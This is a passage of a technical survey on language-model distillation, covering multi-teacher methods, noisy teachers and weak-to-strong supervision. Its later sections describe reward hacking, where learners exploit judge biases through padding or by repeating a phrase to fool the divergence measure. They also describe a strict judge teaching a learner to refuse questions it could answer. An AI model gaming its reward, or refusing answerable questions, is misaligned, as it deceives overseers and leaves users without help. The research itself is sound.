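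With the teacher at temperature 1, all the on-policy methods clearly beat cloning, and the two that used forward KL reached about 40%. At temperature 4, cloning left the learner below the 9.09% it had scored before training, and standard on-policy distillation also failed. NAIL with reverse KL still improved the learner. According to the main text, this was the only method that worked, but the appendix reports that NAIL with forward KL also ended above 9.09%.

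The second test is less artificial than the sums but still unusual, because an engineer with such a teacher could lower its temperature. With ordinary teachers, who writes the text may matter less. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the writer, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate separately, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Forward KL worked well whoever wrote the text, while reverse KL did better on text the learner wrote. Learner-written text improved results on harder versions of an arithmetic task, but that advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

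### Mistakes that more labels cannot remove

Even unlimited labels may not identify the good expert. Suppose a teacher picks one token 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. The teacher could be an expert that always picks the first token, with noise added, or a noiseless expert that mixes the two. Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume either that the learner knows the noise exactly, which they concede is often unrealistic, or that the good expert is deterministic and α(1 + ρ) is below 1.

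The second condition ensures that the right action is the most likely label in every state, because the right action has probability at least 1 − α and each wrong action has probability at most αρ. The teacher can be wrong more than half the time if its errors are spread over several actions. With α = 0.6, for example, the condition holds as long as each wrong action receives less than two-thirds of the noise.

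Consistent teacher errors break this condition. A teacher that errs at random 5% of the time in every state may have the same average error rate as one that always recommends the same wrong action in 5% of states, but in the second teacher's bad states, every label is wrong. The learner can't distinguish these labels from those of a good deterministic expert, so NAIL would copy the mistake as faithfully as cloning would.

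Some errors always take the same form but occur only occasionally. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end an eight-item list one item early in about 20% of their answers. The learners almost never did this at first. After 42 steps of on-policy distillation, forward KL had raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL by less than 0.05 points. Reverse KL changes a token's score in proportion to how often the learner already picks it, so an error the learner rarely makes gets little reinforcement.

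In part, this protection only delays the error. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 learners for 210 steps with reverse KL, three of eight runs acquired the error. A learner that already made it in 0.11% of its answers acquired it within 42 steps. Because the error was not the teachers' most likely output, the condition for a deterministic expert holds, and NAILGUN's voting should remove the error. But greedy tests can miss the error in a model that will later sample its answers, so Li and colleagues recommend checking sampled outputs too.

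The noise model also assumes that the teacher is as reliable on the learner's text as on its own. Thinking Machines Lab gives a counterexample in which the learner treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher, which can solve the problem itself, gives low scores to the tokens that led to the error but does not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the text before it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) finds that training on text that already contains an error can reinforce the error. On-policy distillation worked when the learner's answers were mostly correct, but could fail when training concentrated on problems the learner got wrong.

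*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a teacher's guidance becomes less effective as the learner's text gets longer, yet the noisy-expert theory predicts the largest gain on long text. The paper also points out that neither this theory nor Viano and colleagues' explains why on-policy distillation is so fragile in practice.

Some of on-policy distillation's success may not come from the teacher. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, checked the teacher's scores for the final-answer tokens against the correct solutions. The scores were low for correct answers or high for wrong ones 31% of the time with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 51% of the time with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The larger teacher gave low scores to nearly all answers, right or wrong. Yet a learner trained only on the attempts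 with misdirected scores improved about as much as one trained on all attempts.

Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave the same negative score to the 20% of tokens to which the learner had assigned the lowest probability. This worked about as well as real distillation on contest mathematics. The learner apparently gained mostly by avoiding its own unlikely tokens, so success on such tasks is weak evidence that it has filtered the noise out of a teacher's advice. The modular sums are better evidence, because a learner that can't yet add cannot find the right digits by becoming more confident in its guesses.

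## Several specialist teachers for one language model

People expect one language model to solve mathematics problems, write code and follow detailed instructions, but the reward for each skill comes from a different source: reference answers for mathematics, tests for code and often a list of criteria for instruction following. Many developers therefore train a separate specialist for each skill with reinforcement learning, then use the specialists as teachers for a single learner.

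*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the version used at Xiaomi. The specialists and the learner all start as copies of one general model. After the specialists are trained, the learner answers prompts on a mixture of subjects, and the specialist for each prompt's subject scores every token of the answer, as a single teacher would.

The comparison of this method with other ways to combine skills used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. In the table, 0 means no better than the general model, and 1 means as good as each specialist in its own subject.

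| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all the skills at once | 0.88 |
| Adding the specialists' changes to the general model's weights | 0.86 |
| Cloning the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one skill after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

When the model learned one skill after another, it got worse at mathematics during the later training in software engineering. Training separate specialists avoids this and lets several teams work in parallel. If one training run fails, only that specialist has to start again.

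Which method scores higher may depend on the setup. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), cloning the specialists' answers gave a higher average score than any version of multi-teacher distillation at all three model sizes tested. However, the cloned answers could be twice as long as those in distillation, and the two methods also used different amounts of computing.

Xiaomi used Ma and colleagues' process to train MiMo-V2-Flash, a released model with 309 billion parameters, which beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve specialists, including ones for mathematics, code and instruction following, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a merger of seven. Neither merger used task rewards. Six of Motif 3's specialists had learned from rewards, but the learner received only the specialists' scores,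 so it had no independent check on their mistakes.

### One teacher for each prompt

Each specialist is a partial teacher. Li and colleagues' largest mathematics specialist scored 69.4% on a 2026 contest, up from 62.6% for its starting model, but its score on one set of coding problems was 49.4%, down from 51.4%. Their instruction-following specialist got worse at mathematics.

These losses are usually small, because outside its subject a specialist still resembles the model it started from. That resemblance may cause less obvious harm. If the mathematics specialist scored the learner's code, for example, it would tend to pull the learner back towards the starting model and undo what the code specialist had taught.

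Developers usually avoid this by giving every prompt a subject label and sending the whole answer to the matching specialist. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), most implementations still work this way. This also takes little compute, since only one teacher has to process each answer, however many teachers there are.

But many collections of prompts have no labels. The skill needed can also change within an answer. For example, an answer may need a derivation, a program that checks it, and a result in a particular data format. If the prompt were labelled "mathematics", the mathematics teacher would score all three parts, though it may be weak at the last two.

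### TrustMOPD: weighting teachers by how much they have changed

*Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustMOPD, which uses no labels and can change the balance between teachers at every token. The method assumes that training has changed a specialist most in the situations where it is useful as a teacher.

At each point in the learner's answer, TrustMOPD compares a teacher's probabilities with those of the reference, which is the model all the teachers started from. For every possible next token v, it calculates

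d(v) = log [p_teacher(v) / p_reference(v)] − the average of this log ratio over all tokens.

The teacher's shift is the square root of the sum of d(v)² over all tokens v. Suppose there are only three tokens and the reference gives each a probability of 1/3. If the teacher gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the values of d are 0.46, −0.23 and −0.23, and the shift is 0.57. A teacher whose probabilities still match the reference's has a shift of 0.

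Raw shifts are misleading because some training runs change a model more than others. On mathematics prompts, the code teacher's average shift was 6.33, higher than the mathematics teacher's 4.08. TrustMOPD therefore divides each teacher's shift by that teacher's average over a fixed sample of answers, which the learner generates before distillation. The result, r, is above 1 where the teacher's shift is larger than its average.

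Each teacher's weight is its r⁷ divided by the sum of r⁷ over all teachers. If three teachers have r values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, their weights are 75%, 21% and 4%. The learner then trains to reduce the weighted sum of its divergences from the teachers.

Sun and colleagues tested this on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, using teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following. Each prompt in one set needed a single skill, while most prompts in the other set combined two. The table gives average scores over five runs and, in brackets, the share of the gap between the untrained learner and the teachers that training closed.

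| | Single-skill prompts | Mostly mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Learner before distillation | 24.89 | 24.89 |
| Best other method without labels | 27.95 (54.4%) | 27.96 (54.5%) |
| TrustMOPD | 30.04 (91.5%) | 30.41 (98.0%) |
| One teacher per prompt, by label | 30.18 (94.0%) | not tested |
| The teachers, each in its own subject | 30.52 | 30.52 |

The other methods without labels were weak baselines. They weighted the teachers equally or randomly, or used one teacher for everything. On single-skill prompts, TrustMOPD can replace missing labels but doesn't improve on correct ones.

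TrustMOPD should have an advantage over label routing on mixed prompts, but Sun and colleagues did not test label routing there because those prompts have no single correct label. The best evidence for changing teachers within an answer is that a version with constant weights throughout each answer scored 0.92 points lower on mixed prompts and only 0.05 lower on the others. The 98% figure also depends on using an exponent of 7. TrustMOPD closed 79% of the gap on mixed prompts with an exponent of 3, and 87% with 9.

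On single-skill prompts, the matching teacher received most of the weight, with 69% in mathematics, 65% in code and 99% in instruction following. In one answer to a mixed prompt, the mathematics teacher had its highest weights around the numbers in the calculation, and the instruction-following teacher dominated the closing explanation.

However, training can shift a teacher without improving it. Sun and colleagues prove that, if a teacher is optimal for its reward with a penalty for leaving the reference, the shift measures how much the choice of the next token matters to that reward. If the reward were faulty, the shift would also be large where the fault mattered, so TrustMOPD would give the teacher more weight where it was wrong. The method also requires more computation than label routing because the reference and all the teachers have to process every answer.

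### Little disagreement, but unequal shares of training

Even when the right teacher is chosen, learning from one teacher may undo what the model learned from another. But the teachers in *Open-MOPD* seldom disagreed strongly. On average, the highest probability that any teacher gave a token was only about 13% higher than the lowest.

Training without the 1% of tokens on which the teachers disagreed most lowered the learner's total score by 0.52 points, and training without the top 20% lowered it by 0.75. Replacing the chosen teacher with an average of all three, except where they strongly disagreed, lowered the score by 0.83. Some of the disputed tokens probably contained specialist knowledge the learner needed.

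The main problem was how training was divided among the subjects. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in training, because its answers averaged 409 tokens and the others about 10,500. Since the loss counted every token equally, instruction following had almost no influence. Three changes corrected this:

- Each subject's tokens receive a weight that gives the subject a third of the total.
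- The weights then move towards subjects in which the learner is still far from its teacher.
- When the learner makes several updates from one batch of answers, it recalculates its own probabilities before each update, so that the teachers' scores are compared with its current policy.

With these changes, the learner recovered 83.4% of the improvement available from the specialists, up from 35.6%. But part of this increase came from a different training schedule, with batches of answers four times as large. The original method recovered 54% on that schedule, so the three changes added about 29 percentage points.

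Li and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. Their loss averages over the tokens in each answer, so short answers count as much as long ones. Instruction following dominated the combined gradient, supplying 94% of it for one learner at the start of training, because its teacher's scores varied much more than the other teachers' scores. Their remedy divides each subject's scores by a measure of their spread, within limits, and improved on plain label routing by 1.2 to 2.4 points. For the two smaller learners, scaling down only the instruction-following scores gave most of the gain and raised the mathematics score by about three points.

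The two studies used different models and teachers, so the averaging may not be the only reason for their opposite results. But an engineer can't tell from the number of prompts which subject will dominate. Averaging within answers may also explain why plain label routing did so well in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which used *Open-MOPD*'s models. More than half of their prompts were also about instruction following.

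### Conflict in the shared parameters

In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for conflict in the learner's parameters instead of in the teachers' token scores. A gradient describes how a small change to each parameter would affect a loss. If the gradients for two teachers have a negative dot product, a small gradient step toward one teacher moves the learner away from the other.

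A Qwen3 learner with 4 billion parameters did slightly better in both mathematics and code when it learned them together than when it learned either alone. Medicine conflicted with both, and the table gives the average scores for those two pairs.

| Training | Mathematics | Medicine | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 15.37 | 41.01 | 52.97 | 41.01 |
| One subject at a time | 44.27 | 47.90 | 60.91 | 47.90 |
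| Both, with label routing | 45.97 | 39.45 | 60.53 | 40.75 |
| Both, with ROAD MOPD | 47.60 | 48.23 | 63.02 | 47.75 |

With label routing, the learner ended up worse at medicine than before any training, even though it had a medical teacher. This is negative transfer, caused by adding a second subject.

ROAD MOPD, Tian and colleagues' remedy, also runs the learner's answer through the other subject's teacher. It first adjusts each token's weight, raising it if both teachers have moved in the same direction from a common reference and lowering it if they have moved in opposite directions.

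ROAD MOPD then calculates the gradient that the other teacher would produce from the same answer, and removes the part of the main gradient that opposes it. For example, if the main gradient is (3, −1) and the other is (0, 2), their dot product is −2, so they conflict. Removing the opposing part leaves (3, 0). With a main gradient of (1, −3), the same step would leave (1, 0), less than a third of the original length, and the learner would lose most of the training signal. ROAD MOPD therefore sets a minimum length for the remaining gradient and removes only as much as that minimum allows.

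Across two pairs of subjects and two sizes of learner, ROAD MOPD scored 5.6 to 8.8 points higher in medicine than label routing. Projecting the gradients and weighting the tokens seem to have much the same effect. When the 4-billion-parameter learner was trained on mathematics and medicine, its medicine score was 47.74 with projection alone, 48.11 with token weights alone and 48.23 with both.

### Updating only when no other teacher strongly objects

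*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) proposes C-MOPD, which gives the teachers for other subjects a limited veto. It uses only the direction of the teachers' scores, not their size. If every teacher gives a token more probability than the learner does, the reward is +1, and if every teacher gives it less, the reward is −1. When the teachers are split, the learner follows the teacher for the prompt's subject unless another teacher strongly disagrees. Then the reward is 0.

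Suppose the learner gives a token in a mathematics answer a probability of 0.30, and the mathematics teacher gives it 0.50. If the code teacher gives it 0.20, the log ratio of the code teacher's probability to the learner's is −0.41, which is within the permitted 0.8, so the token gets +1. If the code teacher gives it 0.10, the log ratio is −1.10 and the learner doesn't update on that token.

Some tolerance is necessary. When Lin and colleagues set it to zero, over 90% of tokens eventually received no update, and the learner did about as well as with label routing. With a tolerance of 0.8, its average score rose by 1.2 points on six mathematics benchmarks and by 2.6 points on three coding benchmarks.

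The gain in mathematics may come from replacing the scores with +1 and −1 rather than from the veto. In a separate test with a single mathematics teacher, that replacement raised the average by 1.0 point. It brought no gain with a code teacher, so the coding result is better evidence for the veto. Lin and colleagues did not test +1 and −1 with several teachers and no veto, which would have separated the two effects.

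### Whether the findings are compatible

These experiments use different definitions of conflict and different sets of teachers:

| | *Open-MOPD* | Tian and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as conflict | One teacher gives a token at least 2.7 times the probability another gives it | The two teachers' gradients have a negative dot product | One teacher would raise a token's probability and another would lower it |
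| Learner | SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion (and 1.7 billion in some tests) | Qwen3, 4 billion |
| Teachers | Mathematics, code, instruction following | Mathematics, code, medicine | Mathematics, code |
| How often it occurs | 0.62% of tokens | 24–40% of mathematics batches and 46–76% of medical batches | Over 90% of tokens get no update late in training with zero tolerance |

The numbers can all be right because they measure different things. Suppose the learner gives a token a probability of 0.50, one teacher gives it 0.52 and another gives it 0.48. *Open-MOPD* would count this as close agreement, since the ratio between the teachers' probabilities is only 1.08. But Lin and colleagues would count it as a conflict, since one teacher would raise the learner's probability and the other would lower it by almost the same amount. If this happened at every token, the two teachers'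 gradients would be almost exactly opposed.

This should become more common as the learner approaches its teachers, because small differences between the teachers can then put them on opposite sides of the learner. Both Tian and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found more conflict later in training. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, gradients also conflicted more often when the teachers disagreed more about tokens. They conflicted in 24% of the mathematics batches with the least disagreement and 40% of those with the most. In medicine, the shares were 46% and 76%.

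Strong disagreement on just 0.62% of tokens could have a large effect. Lin and colleagues trained a learner on only the tokens that its mathematics teacher strongly preferred, less than 1.5% of the total, and it did as well as with normal distillation. A teacher that differs sharply from the other teachers often differs from the learner too, which would help explain why *Open-MOPD*'s learner got worse without its most disputed tokens.

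The choice of subjects explains some of the remaining difference. *Open-MOPD* did not include medicine, and Tian and colleagues found little conflict between mathematics and code. They also tried *Open-MOPD*'s method on their own teachers. When the 4-billion-parameter learner was trained on code and medicine, the method raised its medicine score from 40.75 to 47.34, nearly as high as ROAD MOPD did. With all three subjects, the method lowered the medicine score from 41.03 to 38.83. Unequal shares of training may therefore cause some of the harm that seems to come from conflict, but they don't explain all of it.

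The findings are compatible if *Open-MOPD*'s conclusion applies only to its own measure and teachers, as the paper words it. An engineer should probably balance the subjects first, because that takes little effort, and then check whether the model still does worse on any subject than it would if trained on that subject alone.

### Teachers that started from a different model

Medicine may have conflicted with the other subjects because Tian and colleagues built its teacher on an 8-billion-parameter model, but built the mathematics and code teachers on the 4-billion-parameter one. The learner could learn from the medical teacher alone, so this difference would have caused trouble only when the teachers were combined.

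How a teacher was trained may matter too. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter learner had difficulty with medical and tool-use teachers trained by supervised learning, but matched a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Medical subject matter is probably not the whole explanation, since the learner also had difficulty with the tool-use teacher.

Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether a teacher's origin matters by replacing their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model of 235 billion parameters. The learner scored 51.5% on a 2025 mathematics contest with the original specialist and 45.6% with the stronger model, almost the same as before distillation. With a version of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score was below 1%.

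Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, try to transfer only what each teacher gained from its specialist training. Their method, delta distillation, compares each teacher with its own base, the model that the teacher was before that training. The target probability of each token v is proportional to

start(v) × [teacher₁(v) / base₁(v)] × [teacher₂(v) / base₂(v)] × …,

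where start(v) is the learner's probability before distillation. Suppose a teacher and its base both give a wordy phrase a probability of 0.4, and the learner starts at 0.1. Ordinary distillation would make the learner wordier. In delta distillation, the ratio is 1, so the teacher's inherited habit has no effect.

Xu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter learner with two teachers, one built on a 7-billion-parameter model and the other on the learner's own starting model. In ordinary distillation, one teacher's contribution to the target was 5.2 times as large as the other's. Delta distillation reduced this ratio to 1.44. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that such ratios may partly reflect how confident the models are rather than how much they learned.

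With two teachers, the better balance made no clear difference to accuracy. With three, delta distillation scored 4.11 points higher in mathematics and 1.95 higher across five benchmarks, but 1.29 lower in science and instruction following. In these tests, all the teachers scored every answer. With label routing and all subjects mixed in each batch, the two methods were about equal.

Delta distillation is identical to ordinary distillation when the teacher and learner start from the same model, so it would not change a process like Ma and colleagues'. It would be a useful test for the medical teacher, which has a different base model. If subtracting that base removed the conflict with mathematics and code, the teacher's origin would explain the conflict better than its subject does.

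## Supervisors weaker than the model they train

The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, and people may be unable to check all of its work. For example, few reviewers could reliably judge a million lines of complicated code. In such cases the supervisor is weaker than the learner, so a learner that copied it perfectly would lose some of its ability.

### Training GPT-4 on a small model's labels

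Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. As a ceiling, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

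(learner's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the learner scores 75%, the learner has recovered half the gap. A learner that copied all the teacher's answers would score 60% and recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute. Nearly all the learners beat their teachers, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

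| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest learners | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest learner with the smallest teacher |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to 40% or more when teacher and learner were close in size | A chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one |
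| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training on the text of the answers first, without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The confidence loss rewards the learner for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. It helped most when the learner was far larger than the teacher, and could hurt performance when the two were similar in size.

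No method worked on all three tasks. The weakest results were on predicting preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Their large models had not been trained to predict a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human ones. The large models' training data also probably included examples of people solving similar tasks, but there would be no such examples for superhuman skills.

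They measured only the preference models' accuracy and did not train another model to maximise the predicted preferences, the step where reward errors do the most damage.

### Extrapolating beyond the teacher

By 2026, several methods used weak teachers to score the learner's own text instead of labelling a fixed dataset. Ordinary on-policy distillation is poorly suited to weak teachers because its loss is lowest when the learner matches the teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter learner trained with this method on a 4-billion-parameter teacher improved quickly, then levelled off near the teacher's score.

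The newer methods, such as delta distillation, use only the changes that training made to the teacher, and are meant to make the learner better than the teacher. If reinforcement learning made a small model more likely to check its arithmetic, the same change might help a large model, even though the small model still calculates badly.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, begin by showing that on-policy distillation is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implied reward. The reward for an answer y is log [p_T(y)/p_ref(y)], where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_ref is that of a reference model, usually the learner before training. A penalty for moving away from the reference has the same weight as this reward. Their method, ExOPD, multiplies the reward by a factor λ greater than 1, so the learner maximises

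λ · E[log (p_T(y)/p_ref(y))] − KL(p_L ‖ p_ref).

The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

p_ref(y) × [p_T(y)/p_ref(y)]^λ.

With λ = 1, the learner's target is the teacher's own policy. Suppose there are two possible answers, and training raised the teacher's probability of the first from 50% to 80%. The learner's target probability for that answer is then 85% with λ = 1.25 and 89% with λ = 1.5.

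In the main experiment, the learner was a 4-billion-parameter model, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning. On four mathematics contests, the learner's average score rose from 15.4% to 46.5% with ordinary distillation and to 48.0% with λ = 1.25. The teacher scored 46.0%, and another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised its score only to 46.9%. On code, ExOPD scored 62.1% and the teacher 61.2%.

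These margins are small, and the figures may be slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues chose λ = 1.25 after comparing settings on the same benchmarks. Training could become unstable with λ = 1.5, and they suggest this happened because the learner exploited tokens whose probability had risen in the teacher for reasons unrelated to quality.

In ExOPD's experiments, a verifier supplied the rewards that trained the teacher, but the learner received no independent reward. The teachers were at least as large as the learner, so the results don't show whether the method works with a weaker teacher.

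### The difference between two weak models

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, apply the idea to weaker teachers. Their method, W2S-OPD, takes two small models, one better than the other, and applies delta distillation's formula to them with an added exponent α. The resulting proxy teacher gives each token v a probability proportional to

p_strong(v) × [p₊(v)/p₋(v)]^α,

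where p₊ is the better small model, p₋ is the worse one, and α sets the strength of the change. The learner starts as a copy of the strong model and trains to match the proxy on its own text. If p₋ is also the strong model, the formula becomes ExOPD's.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the strong model gives the right one a probability of 0.6. Training raised a small model's probability for that token from 0.2 to 0.4. Ordinary distillation would pull the strong model down to 0.4. W2S-OPD instead uses the change in the small model's odds, which rose from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. With α = 1, the same factor raises the strong model's odds from 3:2 to 4:1, which is a probability of 0.8.

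The table gives average scores for an 8-billion-parameter learner with three kinds of pair.

| Pair of weak models | Mathematics | Code | Independent information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learner before training) | 17.0 | 57.6 | – |
| A 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 | A verifier, to train the small model |
| A 4B model and a 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 | None |
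| A 4B model with a correct hint and with a wrong one | 18.4 | 58.7 | Reference solutions |

With the first pair, the learner beat its 4B expert in mathematics (48.8) but not in code (61.5). Ordinary distillation from that expert gave 46.5 and 58.7. The result with the second pair is more surprising, because both models were worse at mathematics than the learner, scoring 14.9 and 1.7, and nobody had trained them for the purpose. The learner still gained six points, which suggests that the difference between a poor model and a worse one can be useful.

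The strength α needs tuning. When it was too small, the learner did worse than with ordinary distillation, and when it was too large, scores fell on most benchmarks. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) points out that the proxy is the exact solution to a problem that balances following the weak models' change in preferences against staying close to the strong model. Engineers can therefore test a pair by combining the frozen models' outputs before training anything.

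No verifier checks the learner during distillation, so W2S-OPD cannot separate the useful changes that reinforcement learning made to the small expert from the accidental ones. If the expert had also become wordier, the proxy would favour wordiness too.

### Amplifying what the verifier supports

On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), the method of Park and colleagues, keeps a verifier in the learner's training. At each token, ordinary reinforcement learning gives a gradient g, which describes how to change the learner's scores for the possible next tokens to earn more verified reward. OPRD also calculates how the weak teacher's scores changed during its own training and keeps only the direction of that change, a vector d of length 1. It then replaces g with

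g + λ(d · g)d.

The part of the gradient g that lies along the teacher's direction d is multiplied by 1 + λ, and the rest is unchanged. With d = (1, 0) and λ at the paper's default of 0.5, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4), so the learner moves faster in the teacher's direction. A gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (−4.5, 4), so the learner moves away from the teacher faster when the verified reward points that way. OPRD phases in this second effect gradually because such gradients are less reliable early in training. If g is zero, it stays zero, so the teacher cannot move the learner without support from the verifier.

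The next table gives results for 4B teachers and 8B learners. Each trained learner's score is an average over five points during training, so it reflects how quickly the learner improved as well as its final performance.

| | Mathematics | Logic and number puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Learner before training | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 39.4 | 41.8 |
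| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Both objectives added together | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| OPRD | 51.9 | 55.2 |

A teacher that solved only 29% of a set of logic puzzles helped its learner reach about 88%. With four specialist teachers, a single learner averaged 58.8 on the puzzles, compared with 47.7 for reinforcement learning on all four tasks and 43.1 for multi-teacher distillation.

Park and colleagues also compared OPRD with W2S-OPD on three tasks, where OPRD averaged 60.8 and W2S-OPD averaged 49.2. They used W2S-OPD's published settings, although the method is sensitive to them. OPRD's learner also received verified rewards throughout, while W2S-OPD's received none, so some of the difference probably comes from the extra information.

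The need for a verifier is also OPRD's main limitation. In one test, nearly all of a small learner's attempts at a puzzle were invalid and earned the same reward, so the gradient vanished. OPRD stayed below 20%, while ordinary distillation, which needs no reward, reached 40.5%.

A correct verifier doesn't remove every bias in the teacher either. On one puzzle, the teacher's training had made its answers much shorter. OPRD amplified this change, and the learner stalled at 52.5%, below reinforcement learning alone. When Park and colleagues measured the teacher's change from a point after its answers had become shorter, the learner reached 89.5%. OPRD's formula keeps a zero gradient at zero, but the method can still lead the learner to a worse solution.

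*Verify Before You Distill* (AllSpark Team, 2026) uses the verifier to decide whether to use the teacher for each prompt. The teacher makes a few attempts, and if enough of them pass, the learner trains on the teacher's token scores. Otherwise, the learner trains on verified reward alone.

### When the supervisor's judgement is the reward

Where there is no verifier, developers often use a person's or a model's judgement as the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as the sum of three parts:

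score = true quality + bias + random noise.

Suppose a plain answer has a true quality of 7, and adding a paragraph of padding lowers it to 6. An unbiased judge scores both answers several times, making random errors with a standard deviation of 5. A second judge makes the same random errors but also gives 2 extra points for the padding, so it scores the padded answer 8 on average. The table shows how often each judge's average scores favour the padded answer.

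| Scores per answer | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 44% | 8% | less than 0.001% |
| Random error and a bonus for padding | 56% | 92% | more than 99.999% |

More scores help the first judge find the better answer, but they make the second judge's mistake almost certain. A learner trained on the second judge's scores can exploit that bias. If each further paragraph lowers true quality by 1 point, but the judge's bias adds 2 points to the score, three more paragraphs raise the score from 7 to 10 while true quality falls from 7 to 4.

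A bias that adds the same amount to every answer's score would do no harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this to detect exploitation. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers. A constant bias in either judge can widen the gap between their scores, but it cannot make one score rise while the other falls. The stronger judge may also be wrong, and if both judges give padded answers higher scores, both scores may rise.

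In distillation, the teacher's token scores can fail in the same way. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that on some tasks, teachers scored a wrong solution higher than a correct one more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size reduced this by only a few percentage points. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a learner whose defective answers were rare at first but became common during training because the teacher gave them high scores. Using larger teachers led to a similar failure.

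A learner can change what the teacher predicts. In *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a learner began to repeat itself, in one case writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times in its answers to mathematics problems. After enough repetitions, the teacher also predicts another one, so the two models agree. Sixteen repetitions reduced the measured divergence between them by a factor of 63 without improving the mathematics. TRAC, a method presented at ACL in 2026, filters the teacher's token rewards because learners exploit errors in them.

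### How twelve verdicts removed a category of answers

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) investigated which of a grader's errors affect the learner's answers to questions it never trained on. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The graders included an answer key and several language models.

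At their default settings, the judges could be too lenient to teach the learner to abstain, so Yue and Vance made them stricter. In one case, the judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer.

The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the learner, Llama-3.1-8B, answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the held-out questions about capitals of former states that it could answer before training, but it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day states.

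To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of a more lenient version of the judge, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 5% of questions about the other former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

A judge's errors about individual answers generalized much less to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the learner it trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, which shows the learner had adapted to that judge's mistakes. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

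The usual measures did not reveal the lost category. Learners trained by strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for learners trained with random rejections and the same overall rate of abstention. Adding judges didn't help. When human raters disagree, an engineer can see that some labels may be wrong, but these judges tended to reject the same answers. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and learners trained on that vote lost 85% to 95% of the category.

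### Eliciting what the learner knows, or teaching it the mistakes

Burns and colleagues hoped that a weak supervisor would only need to elicit abilities a strong model already has. A model that can write complicated code can probably also detect, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked, so even flawed labels might be enough to indicate the intended task. They also discuss the risk that the model instead learns to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.
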